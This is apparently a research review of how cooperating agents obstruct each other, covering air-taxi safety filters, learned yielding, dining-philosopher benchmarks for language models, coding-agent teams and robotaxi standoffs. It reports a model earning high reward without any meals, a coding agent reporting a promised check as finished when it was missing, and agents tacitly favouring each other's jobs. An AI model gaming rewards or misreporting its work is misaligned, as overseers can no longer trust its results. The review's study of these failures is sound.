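Many designs add a safety filter to a learned policy. The filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and changes any that would lead to a collision. Finding a safe action is manageable with two aircraft, but a third can make it impossible. For example, an air taxi cannot avoid both of the others if it can avoid one only by moving at least 300 metres to the left and the other only by moving at least 200 metres to the right.

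Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, analyse how avoiding one conflict can cause another. For any two air taxis, a computer can work out the safe set, meaning all the combinations of position, heading and speed from which they can still avoid each other. With three air taxis, every pair can be inside its safe set even though the three cannot all avoid one another. Engineers call this a leaky corner. In one example, three simulated air taxis start in a leaky corner and lose separation even though all three try to stay apart. Jammed agents on a grid can wait while a planner rearranges them, but these air taxis must keep flying at 60 knots or more.

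Calculating every leaky corner would take too much computing, so Choi and colleagues instead calculate the potential conflict range, the distance beyond which an air taxi can avoid another whatever the other does. With a required separation of 2,200 feet, the range is 4,600 feet. If only one neighbour is within it, the two can coordinate while other aircraft keep clear. The danger arises when two or more neighbours are within the range at once.

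They then divide the work between three components:

- The learned policy chooses an action. In training, it loses points when more than one neighbour is within the range and approaching, and it loses more the closer they are and the faster they approach. A single close neighbour costs nothing.
- A prioritisation module picks the neighbour with which a collision is most imminent.
- The safety filter makes the smallest change to the action that keeps this pair safe.

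The policy is therefore meant to avoid crowded situations, so that the filter rarely handles more than one neighbour. The filter is off for the first half of training, because a strict filter would stop the agents from exploring. It is then switched on, and the separation it requires rises gradually from zero.

The researchers tested this on imagined peak traffic around San Francisco. In the merging scenario, eight air taxis join a single corridor. In the crossing scenario, sixteen fly along two intersecting corridors. The table gives averages over 25 runs. "Near collisions" is the percentage of recorded moments at which air taxis were closer together than the required separation, and "crowded" is the percentage at which several were within the conflict range.

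| Scenario | Training | Travel time, seconds | Near collisions | Crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | No filter, no penalty | 676 | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merging | Filter only | 618 | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merging | Filter and crowding penalty | 451 | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Crossing | No filter, no penalty | 987 | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Crossing | Filter only | 781 | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Crossing | Filter and crowding penalty | 661 | 0.056% | 1.6% |

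The full method cut travel time by a third in both scenarios. It also reduced near collisions by about 60% in the merging scenario, but in the crossing scenario it was hardly safer than training with no safety measures. Training with the filter alone more than doubled near collisions there, and the crowding penalty offset the increase. Adding a safety filter to training therefore does not necessarily make traffic safer.

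A test with three small physical drones showed how a filter can obstruct a teammate. The drones had to pass through two shared waypoints. In one group, which had trained without the filter but flew with it, a drone missed its first waypoint because the filter kept it away from the others, and it went round again. That group took 25.3 seconds, compared with 13.0 for drones trained with the full method. The mathematical guarantee covers only pairs of aircraft, because the manoeuvres of an air taxi's neighbours may still interfere with one another.

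### One agent yields and the other does not

The air taxis use the filter to coordinate, but two learning agents can also settle between themselves who gives way. In Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, two agents start at the edges of a 64-by-64 grid, and each must reach the opposite edge. Each agent has its own reward, with points for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. Their paths either meet head-on or cross at a right angle.

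Although the two starting positions were symmetrical, the agents learned different roles. One went straight across, while the other stepped out of its way in the head-on version and waited for it in the crossing version. Which agent took which role depended on which happened to find the reward first.

The game of hawks and doves, which biologists use to model animal conflicts, has the same structure. Illustrative rewards for A and B are as follows.

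| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −100, −100 | 10, 8 |
| **A avoids** | 8, 10 | 8, 8 |

If A goes straight, B gets 8 by avoiding and −100 by going straight, so B avoids. If B avoids, A gets 10 by going straight and only 8 by avoiding, so A goes straight. A going straight while B avoids is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and so is the reverse. The pair earns 18 in total, more than the 16 it would earn if both avoided.

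The arrangement is efficient but unfair, because the same agent loses 2 points at every meeting. The earlier definition of obstruction does not detect this loss, because an agent that always yields gets 8 whatever the other does. Taking turns would give each an average of 9, but the agents would need a signal that both can see, such as a rule that traffic from the right goes first. Choosing at random without such a signal doesn't help, because in the equilibrium where both agents do this, each goes straight in about one meeting in 55 and still averages 8.

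Reddi and Vinnicombe tested only agents that had trained together. If a designer picked one agent at random from each of two such pairs, there would be a one-in-four chance that both go straight and collide, and the same chance that both yield, which wastes time and could leave them waiting for each other. Agents with a shared reward could clash in the same way.

A similar imbalance can arise between companies. Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery fleets over the Dallas area. Drones in the same fleet shared a policy, which each fleet trained separately and kept private. The fleets reached an equilibrium that kept the drones safely apart but tended to favour the fleet with the stronger drones, such as those with better sensing or higher speed. Even when the drones were identical,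 one type of policy could do better at the other's expense.

Part of the reason may be that each drone considers only those that will reach the next bottleneck before it. The drone behind has to adjust to the one in front, which would favour a fleet whose drones usually arrive first. The company with the slower drones could be at a disadvantage on every delivery. The policy also learned to fly safely alongside a fleet that followed fixed rules, but it had trained with that fleet, so the result doesn't show how it would behave around a third company's drones.

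### Separation against flow

Aircraft could avoid all conflicts by staying on the ground, so designers have to decide how much delay to accept for a given amount of safety. Sharifi and colleagues publish the weights in their reward, which show how they made this trade-off. A drone loses 0.002 points for each minute of delay, or 0.022 if it spends that minute near its minimum speed. It loses 1 point for a near collision, as much as for 500 minutes of ordinary delay. It loses 0.05 points for spending a single 3-second step 300 metres from another drone, as much as for 25 minutes of ordinary delay.

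These weights are sensible for safety, but they give a drone little incentive to avoid short delays. They also include no penalty for delaying others, such as the drones queuing behind one that slows down.

Aziz and Wei handle the trade-off differently, rewarding aircraft for flying near their preferred speed only when no conflict is in sight. Once one is, only penalties apply. Since these aircraft can hover, stopping in mid-air may then be the easiest way to avoid a penalty, but it could obstruct aircraft behind them.

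Choi and colleagues compared nine ways of training small simulated drones, and their results show that too much caution can keep drones from reaching their waypoints. Drones trained with the most cautious version were in crowded situations 2.7% of the time, half as often as those trained with the full method. But they reached an average of only 1.26 of their two waypoints, compared with 1.78 for the full method.

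In the merging scenario, however, the full method improved both separation and flow, probably because air taxis that spread out early need fewer detours later. A trade-off is more likely once there is no room left to spread out, which is also when Sunil and colleagues expect the domino effect to begin.

### From the simulator to real airspace

Even a perfect score in simulation is weak evidence about rare events. In two of their three sectors, Brittain and colleagues recorded no loss of separation in 200 episodes of 30 aircraft, or 6,000 flights. By a standard statistical rule, no failures in 6,000 independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 1 in 2,000. Flights in the same episode are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. At a rate of 1 in 2,000, airspace with several thousand daily flights would have losses of separation every day.

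The simulations also leave out several things that could cause conflicts. Brittain and colleagues simulate only Airbus A320s that never leave their routes. Aziz and Wei assume error-free communication. Choi and colleagues model only horizontal movement, and in their physical test a motion-capture system gave each drone the others' positions. Real aircraft have to work with late or missing information, which leaves less time to detect a new conflict created by a manoeuvre.

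A simulator can also stop one conflict from causing others. When two drones in Sharifi and colleagues' simulation come within 100 metres of each other, the program removes both. After a real near miss, the two drones would still be swerving through busy airspace and could cause further conflicts.

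## Experiments on shared resources and shared code

Agents that share a key, a fork or a source file also have to learn when to give it up, because the others can't use it until the agent holding it lets go. By contrast, an aircraft at a busy junction gets out of the next one's way just by crossing.

### Apples, keys and doors

DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes an early experiment of this kind, the 2017 Gathering game. Two agents collect apples, and each earns its own reward. Either can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game, but firing earns no reward. When apples were plentiful, the agents learned to leave each other alone. As apples became scarcer, they fired more often, because an agent whose rival is out of the game has the remaining apples to itself. Agents capable of more complex strategies also fired more, regardless of how many apples there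 were. In a second game, Wolfpack, which required close coordination, greater capability led to more cooperation.

The Gathering agents are rivals, and a shared reward would remove their motive for firing. Malenfant and Richards (2026), in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, gave agents a reason to help each other and found that they still did not learn to do so. Two agents on a small grid each have a door to open, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 points for opening its own door, and each agent receives another point if both doors are open within 150 steps. To earn that extra point, the first agent has to drop the key for the second after opening its own door. Each agent sees only the nine cells around its position and is not told whether its partner has already used the key. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a hidden gift.

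An agent that keeps the key can reduce its partner's reward by 1.5 points and its own by 1. Unlike the selfish agent's reward in the earlier factory example, this reward already favours giving up the key, but the learners don't discover this.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine algorithms, including VDN, QMIX and MAPPO. With all nine, the agents opened both doors less often than agents that moved at random. MAPPO agents still learned to open their own doors, but VDN and QMIX agents largely stopped doing so.

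Dropping the key earns a reward only later, and only if the partner finds the key, reaches its door and opens it. Early in training the partner seldom manages this. Suppose the partner succeeds after 2% of well-timed drops, earning 1 point, and that one drop in ten comes too early, before the agent has opened its own door, and loses it 0.5 points. The average drop is then worth 0.9 × 0.02 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.032 points. A learner that averages over its drops will stop dropping the key, an example of relative overgeneralization, as in the climbing game. Its partner then has even fewer chances to practise with the key.

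Malenfant and Richards told each agent whether it was holding the key and whether its door was open, which could help it tell a well-timed drop from an early one, but success stayed below the random level. Showing each agent its own last action did help. The agents' networks have a memory, so an agent could now connect the later reward with having dropped the key. Plain policy-gradient agents then did much better than random ones, but MAPPO, QMIX and a third multi-agent method, COMA, still failed. The researchers suspect that methods like MAPPO fail partly because they limit how far each update can change the policy, but they have not settled the question.

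Even the successful agents' results varied widely. Malenfant and Richards reduced the variation with a correction for how the joint reward depends on the partner's changing policy. The best version uses the agent's own policy in place of its partner's, so the agent needs no access to the partner. LOLA, an older method that needs this access, reached similar typical success rates but less consistently. The correction works only if the designer can split the reward into individual and joint parts, and the experiments covered only two agents.

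### The dining philosophers

Recent experiments on shared resources mostly use language models as agents. Researchers usually take an existing model, describe the task in words and test what it does. Of the language-model experiments below, only one trained agents by reinforcement learning on the task, using two Qwen models. The others test how well a model's general training prepares it to share, and a team trained together on the task may learn to behave differently.

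The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra introduced in 1965, is the standard illustration of deadlock. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at the same moment, each then waits for a neighbour to put one down, and nobody eats.

The benchmark *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, February 2026) puts five copies of the same language model around such a table. At each step, an agent can reach for its left or right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. An agent that gets both forks eats, and the program then puts the forks back. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is in use and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. It also counts as deadlocked if the agents haven't eaten the required number of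 meals after 30 steps. The results table covers agents that could not communicate, from 20 or 30 runs each.

| Agent | Deadlock, all acting at once | 95% confidence interval | Meals per step, all at once | Deadlock, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 11–47% | 0.45 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 34–74% | 0.46 | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 48–86% | 0.44 | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 59–88% | 0.27 | 0% |
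| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 74–97% | 0.15 | 0% |
| Random actions | 13% | 5–30% | 0.30 | 0% |

Every model deadlocked more often than the random agents, although there were too few runs to be sure of the difference for GPT-5.2. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok each served about 50% more meals than the random agents, which seldom deadlocked but wasted many of their moves.

Claude's 60% deadlock rate when taking turns has a different cause. In the deadlocked runs, it spent about 36% of its actions waiting, compared with 11% for Gemini, and most of its other actions were failed attempts to grab a fork. No agent ever held two forks, and the runs timed out. This is closer to livelock than to a circle of waiting agents.

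Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most.

| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 87% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5% | 0.59 |
| Instruction to wait a random time before grabbing | 0% | 0.28 |
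| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

Under the last instruction, even-numbered philosophers reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered ones for the left. At least one pair of neighbours therefore reaches first for the same fork. Only one of them can get it and the other has none, so the five can't each end up holding one fork.

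With a single round of messages, the agents announce their plans simultaneously and cannot revise them. Three rounds let them settle on different plans, and they then followed their announced plans 76% of the time. The extra rounds require four to five times as many calls to the model, whereas an instruction adds almost no overhead. Showing the agents earlier steps of the game made no detectable difference.

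Deadlock is rarer with ten philosophers because each of the ten must hold exactly one fork at the same moment. This is consistent with the models of robot teams, in which more robots crowd the same floor, because each new philosopher brings another fork.

In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's experiments, both the protocol and the model affected how often agents deadlocked. Under identical rules, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%, although the paper concludes that the protocol decides the outcome and the model's capability does not. They tested changes to the messages and instructions only on Gemini, with 20 runs for most changes, so a change that produced no deadlocks in 20 runs could still have a true deadlock rate of up to about 16%.

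### A high reward without a meal

In June 2026, the same researchers published a follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. It covers 630 runs, with seven models, three table sizes and 30 runs for each combination. The agents take turns in random order for five rounds, and each run gets a score:

reward = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance − 0.1 × idling.

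The first term is 1 if the run ends without a deadlock and 0 otherwise. Throughput is meals divided by turns, and there are 25 turns for five philosophers. Variance measures how unequally the meals are shared, and idling is the fraction of actions spent on a "think" command that does nothing. The table converts throughput for five philosophers into meals per run.

| Model | Reward | Runs ending in deadlock | Meals per run |
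|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.866 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.848 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.827 | 17% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.676 | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.454 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.128 | 87% | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 0.092 | 90% | 0.2 |

Mistral-Small scored an average of 0.827 without serving any meals. It received an average of 0.833 for avoiding deadlock in 25 of 30 runs and lost 0.006 for idling. In a smaller experiment, the software could not read another model's replies, so that model's agents never acted, yet it scored a perfect 1.0 every time.

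Hasan and BusiReddyGari trace the problem to the no-deadlock bonus, which doesn't depend on anyone eating. The variance term makes the problem worse.

| Meals in a run | Gain from throughput | Loss from variance | Net effect on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.048 | −0.028 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.072 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.060 | 0.072 | −0.012 |
| 4 | 0.080 | 0.048 | +0.032 |
| 5 | 0.100 | 0 | +0.100 |

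The first three meals lower the reward. All four commercial models lost more to variance than they gained from throughput, so each would have scored slightly higher by serving no meals, if its deadlock and idling rates had stayed the same. A learner that starts with no meals has to get past the first three before eating raises the reward.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this reward with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and favours the better ones. Over 30 test runs, the trained model served about 6 meals and deadlocked 27 times, while the untrained one served about 15 and deadlocked 26 times. The trained model's reward was also low and did not differ significantly from the untrained model's, so training does not appear to have taught it to collect reward without eating. It did not teach the model to avoid deadlock either. The researchers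 trained this model only once, for 16 steps of six episodes each, and the reward peaked at step nine before falling back, so the result is weak evidence of what longer or better training would do.

Mistral's score is the more useful warning, because a team can avoid deadlock by never picking up a fork, just as aircraft can avoid conflicts by staying on the ground. A study that reports a combined reward without the number of completed tasks can therefore rank an inactive team above a productive one. Giving the bonus only when somebody has eaten would be a natural fix, but nobody has tested it in this game, and the penalty on the first few meals would remain.

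### Queue-jumping and duplicated work

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents in 15 office-like and market-like scenarios, again without training them. In one scenario, several agents need cheap computing time and can pay a fee to guarantee their place in the queue. Some agents repeatedly took the cheap slots, leaving others with slower or more expensive service and unfinished jobs. In some cases two agents favoured each other's jobs without explicitly agreeing to. Warnings to behave fairly were often ineffective while the rules still allowed queue-jumping.

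In other scenarios, which concern the division of work, agents duplicated each other's tasks when instructions were unclear. They did worst when their roles were partly specified, and their own adjustments clashed with the parts the instructions had fixed. They did well when roles were completely clear, because they followed them, and also when roles were very vague, because they worked out a division themselves.

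Agents also left their assigned roles when the team shared a reward and each agent lost points for being idle. In Aina and Ha's tunnel, some teams did well because surplus agents stayed idle, which a penalty meant to prevent shirking would discourage. Huang and colleagues built each scenario to bring out a particular failure, so their results show that these failures can occur, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

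### Two coding agents, two features

Programmers sharing a codebase face both problems, since they can duplicate work and can also block each other by changing the same lines. In January 2026, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, introduced 652 tasks based on 12 open-source software libraries. Each task works as follows:

1. Two agents start from identical copies of the code, and each receives one feature to add.
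2. They work in separate copies and can send each other messages, but neither can see the other's code.
3. The program merges their changes with git, the standard tool for combining programmers' work. A small language model resolves trivial clashes such as differences in formatting.
4. The task counts as a success only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

In the "solo" baseline, one agent adds both features. Every task has a joint solution, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions for the two features conflict unless someone adapts them to each other.

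Khatua and colleagues report in their abstract that teams had a success rate 30% lower on average than single agents. In the introduction, they report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks as teams, around 50% lower than solo. These figures are consistent if both differences are relative. In the conclusion, they describe 25% as roughly half the solo rate, so a single agent succeeded in about 50% of tasks and the gap was about 25 percentage points. The 30% is an average over five models, including two Qwen models whose success rates were low even alone and so had less room to fall.

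The researchers also tested larger teams on 46 tasks from three of the benchmark's 34 task sets. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These tasks must be easier than most, since pairs of the leading models succeeded only 25% of the time overall. Part of the decline may be because larger teams had more features that all needed to pass. If each extra agent added one feature, and each feature independently had an 83% chance of passing (the rate that gives 68.6% for two), success would fall to 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that extra agents did get in each other's way.

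The decline is less steep in other kinds of work. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests how well models plan tasks for teams of embodied agents such as robots. Average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four.

### Why messages did not help

The CooperBench agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. This reduced merge conflicts for most models, but no model succeeded significantly more often than when its agents couldn't communicate. Khatua and colleagues explain that agreeing on who edits which lines prevents merge conflicts, but the code can still fail if the agents haven't agreed on what it should do. In one example, two agents divided up the lines successfully but never discussed the values that their pieces of code would pass to each other.

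When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that asked more questions had more conflicts, probably because they were already having trouble.

The researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause. In 42%, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. For example, one said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported it as finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't find out because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were failures to communicate, such as unanswered questions.

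The gap between the solo baseline and the team includes the effect of missing information as well as obstruction. A single agent has no partner to get in its way, but it also knows both sets of requirements from the start.

### Newer models and teams with a leader

The early figures no longer describe the best systems. The CooperBench project compared three arrangements on its results page in May 2026 (CooperBench, 2026). In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify the model in that comparison as GPT-5.5 and recalculate its scores after auditing the benchmark. They judged 183 of the 652 tasks faulty, for example because the instructions called a setting "compress" while the hidden test looked for "compression".

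| Arrangement, GPT-5.5 | All 652 tasks | 469 tasks left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal partners with shared git | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Team with a leader and a shared task list | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Two equal partners still do worse than one agent, but the relative gap is about 9%, compared with 50% for GPT-5. Part of the improvement may come from the shared git repository, which the agents in the original tests did not have. A team with a leader does better than a single agent.

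Relic is a system without a permanent leader. When a problem keeps recurring, its agents can propose a rule, such as a review for every change to shared code, and the software enforces the rule if it is approved. Relic solved 79.1% of the 469 tasks, more than the team with a leader, but Relic used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6. On the 616 tasks before the exclusions, it was half a point behind that team. A fairer comparison used Claude Opus 4.6 throughout, on 47 tasks. One agent solved 26, two ordinary partners solved 13, and two partners with Relic solved 28. The large gap between one agent and two ordinary partners had therefore not disappeared for every model.

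Enforcing a rule seems to work better than only telling agents about it. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues tested whether rules from earlier projects helped teams of new agents. The teams passed 25.4% of tests without the rules, 34.6% when given the rules as text, and 41.2% when the software also enforced them.

In October 2026, the AI company Cohere tested teams with a leader against single agents by having them rebuild 200 programs from scratch, in a study covered by @IT's *GPT、Claude、Gemini「理想の上司」は？*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1% alone and 61.8% with a leader and workers. More detailed instructions raised the single agent to 57.7% and the team to 63.1%, so better instructions gave the single agent much of the team's advantage. The teams cost four to seven times as much as the single agent.

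Cohere also varied the number of workers. The score kept rising with up to 16 workers investigating the original program, because each one brought back new information. For workers writing code, the score rose from two workers to four and then fell slightly, as the leader split the same plan into smaller pieces. This looks like the peak in the team-size models, but the fall was small and may not have come from workers blocking each other.

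Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), also from October, compared single agents with teams for two newer models, GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each at two levels of reasoning effort. The teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as the single agents, and the scores differed significantly in only one of four comparisons. By late 2026, then, a well-organised team could beat a single agent at coding, but giving a single agent more time to reason was often a reasonable alternative.

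### When nobody is in charge

A leader can divide up the work only if one person or program knows all of it. In a large company, two developers may each send an agent into the same code without knowing about the other. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026), Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues built 155 pairs of requests to test this situation. In "contradictory" pairs, the obvious solutions conflict, but a joint solution can satisfy both requests. For example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, another wants an option to sort it in descending order, and both agents replace the same line. In "complementary" pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together, such as when one produces data that the other reads.

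The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of these pairs. Cost is relative to one agent handling both requests.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary | Cost, contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, aware of each other | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
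| Two at once, with agreed checkpoints | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |
| One after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |

Knowing about the partner made no significant difference. The best messaging arrangement, in which each agent had its own inbox, reached 32% and 77% but cost more than twice as much as one agent on contradictory pairs. Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed the same pattern. On contradictory pairs, they averaged 19% when the agents worked at the same time and 60% when they took turns, which matched one agent given both requests.

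Mediratta and colleagues come closer than CooperBench to measuring obstruction, because they also tested each agent's work separately. In 58% of the failures on contradictory pairs, each agent's half passed its own tests, but no way of combining the halves worked. Each agent would have succeeded without the other, which is the absence baseline from the start of this reference. Most single-agent failures, by contrast, came from ordinary programming mistakes.

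Agents that work in turn can still undo each other's work. When the two requests contradicted each other, the second agent overwrote the first one's code in 23% of hand-offs. Across runs where agents worked in turn, the tests for the first request passed in 37% of cases with overwriting and 73% without, while the second agent's success rate hardly changed. Some of that difference may be because harder pairs of requests lead to more overwriting.

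Overwriting rose from 15% to 30% of hand-offs when agents could see a record of who had changed what. The researchers had expected that the record might help the second agent preserve earlier edits. In the transcripts, agents often appeared to compare the labelled edits with their own request, take them for a failed attempt at it, and replace them. Without the record, agents sometimes treated the same code as part of the existing program and built on it.

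Taking turns is the best of these arrangements for two agents, but with 100 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others. The company Cursor ran into a similar bottleneck when its coding agents used locks to take turns with shared files.

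## Reports from deployed agents and vehicles

Company accounts, local news and regulators' decisions show that agents obstruct each other outside the laboratory, and sometimes describe the consequences. They seldom show how often or why this happens, and companies rarely publish the logs needed to explain a jam.

As far as is publicly known, nobody used multi-agent reinforcement learning to jointly train the coding agents or robotaxis described here. A standoff between two robotaxis from one fleet is therefore an example of cooperating agents obstructing each other, but not evidence of what such training produces.

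### Cursor's coding agents

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of coding agents on a single project. At first the agents were all equals. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor used a lock, which only one agent could hold at a time.

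Agents held locks for too long or did not release them. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting. Some agents failed while holding a lock, some tried to acquire a lock they already held, and others changed the file without acquiring the lock.

A single lock limits total output however many agents share it. If each agent needs the lock for a third of its working time, the group can do at most three agents' worth of work, because the lock is then in constant use. Adding more agents only makes the queue longer. If waiting for one lock caused the whole loss, Cursor's agents must have needed it for between a third and a half of their working time. This estimate is rough, because Lin doesn't explain how Cursor measured the slowdown.

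Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents still made little progress. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, much like the agents in the climbing game, although Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy.

The arrangement that worked gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed the tasks without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Hundreds of workers could add changes to the same branch with few conflicts. Cursor also tried an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

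This is consistent with the newer CooperBench results, in which a team with a leader did better than equal partners. But Lin also gives much of the credit to the choice of model and the wording of the prompts, and does not compare the arrangements under controlled conditions.

In Cursor's best-known test, the agents spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote over a million lines of code. Outsiders mainly questioned the browser itself. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, noted that people were sceptical, especially when they found that the project's automated checks were failing and that it had no build instructions. Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison followed them and got a working browser that displayed pages legibly, with some obvious glitches. His test confirms that the agents built something that runs,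 but Cursor remains the only source for the slowdown under locks.

### Conflicting changes on GitHub

Data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, can show how often coding agents' changes clash. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, that five kinds of agent submitted to 2,807 open-source projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same project.

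They then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 projects and were able to try merging the two changes for 716 of the pairs. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs written by the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs written by two different kinds. This gap looks like the one between self-play and cross-play, but the two groups of pairs come from different projects. Only 122 projects had overlapping requests from different kinds of agent, and any two changes may be more likely to conflict in those projects.

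A conflict rate can understate obstruction because it misses changes that merge cleanly but don't work together, as in CooperBench. It can also overstate obstruction because some pairs may be alternative attempts at the same job, when the project's owner wanted only one. In 15.1% of the conflicts, both agents had added a file with the same name but different contents, which could be duplicated work or two versions that the owner meant to choose between.

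*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) reports a higher rate, with 27.67% of agents' pull requests conflicting with the project's main code. However, it covers only unmerged requests, about 15% of the 932,791 in its source. If all the merged requests had been free of conflicts, the overall rate would be about 4%. The true rate is probably higher, since developers may have resolved some conflicts before merging. Xu and colleagues cite 27.67% as the rate for all agent-written requests. The 27.67% also includes conflicts with code that people wrote, so it doesn't measure how often agents obstruct each other.

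### Robotaxis that block each other

The clearest public cases involve the robotaxi company Waymo. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026), a 21-second video published in August, shows two Waymo cars blocking each other from turning in Miami Beach, Florida. Miami New Times reported that traffic built up behind one of them before one car turned right. The newspaper could not establish when this happened, and Waymo did not immediately reply to its questions.

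The two cars may have been deadlocked, like the two cautious drones described earlier. But the video would look much the same if one car had been waiting for help from remote staff. It also doesn't show how long they had been there before someone started filming.

ABC News' *Waymo cars in apparent ‘standoff’ cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a standoff between Waymo cars in San Francisco. According to California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, Waymo confirmed the incident and said two empty cars were making a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street. The two cars touched and stopped. They blocked a third Waymo, which blocked a man who had just driven out of a garage. Carscoops reported that a Waymo employee had to come and clear the cars by hand. Stopping after a collision is a sensible rule for a single car, but on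 this narrow street it also delayed another car in the fleet and a resident.

The largest build-up was in Atlanta, where WSB-TV reported in May 2026 that empty Waymos kept driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street, and turning round. One neighbour thought 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning, but may have counted some more than once. Residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, according to Good Morning America's *Empty Waymo vehicles swarm Atlanta cul-de-sac* (2026).

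The jam happened after residents put out a children's safety sign to keep the cars away. Gadget Review's *Empty Waymo Robotaxis Swarm Atlanta Neighborhood, Circle Cul-De-Sac For Hours* reports eight stuck cars, while BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta*, drawing on CBS News, reports a dozen or more. The sign started the jam, and the stuck cars then probably blocked those that arrived later, so only part of the delay was obstruction between robotaxis.

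Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that its cars wait in certain busy areas to respond quickly to demand (*Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*). According to Gadget Review, Waymo fixed the routing but gave no technical explanation. It is therefore unclear whether each car chose the street separately, which would be a failure to coordinate, or a central program sent them all there, which would be a dispatching error instead.

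Cars from different fleets can also block each other. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) describes a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and trapped a Tesla robotaxi between itself and another Waymo. The companies are rivals, so the cars were not cooperating, although neither company benefits from a blocked street.

### Robotaxis that block other traffic

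In many other incidents, stopped robotaxis delayed people, with no sign that the cars had blocked each other. The most serious involved an ambulance in Austin on its way to a shooting that left three people dead and 14 injured. BGR describes a Waymo that stood across the road in front of the ambulance, crept forward, stopped again and then pulled into a parking garage. The account doesn't establish how much time the ambulance lost or whether the delay harmed anyone. In September 2026, an empty Waymo got in the way of a fire engine in the same city, according to AutoSpies' *Austin Waymo Forces Stand Off With Fire Truck*.

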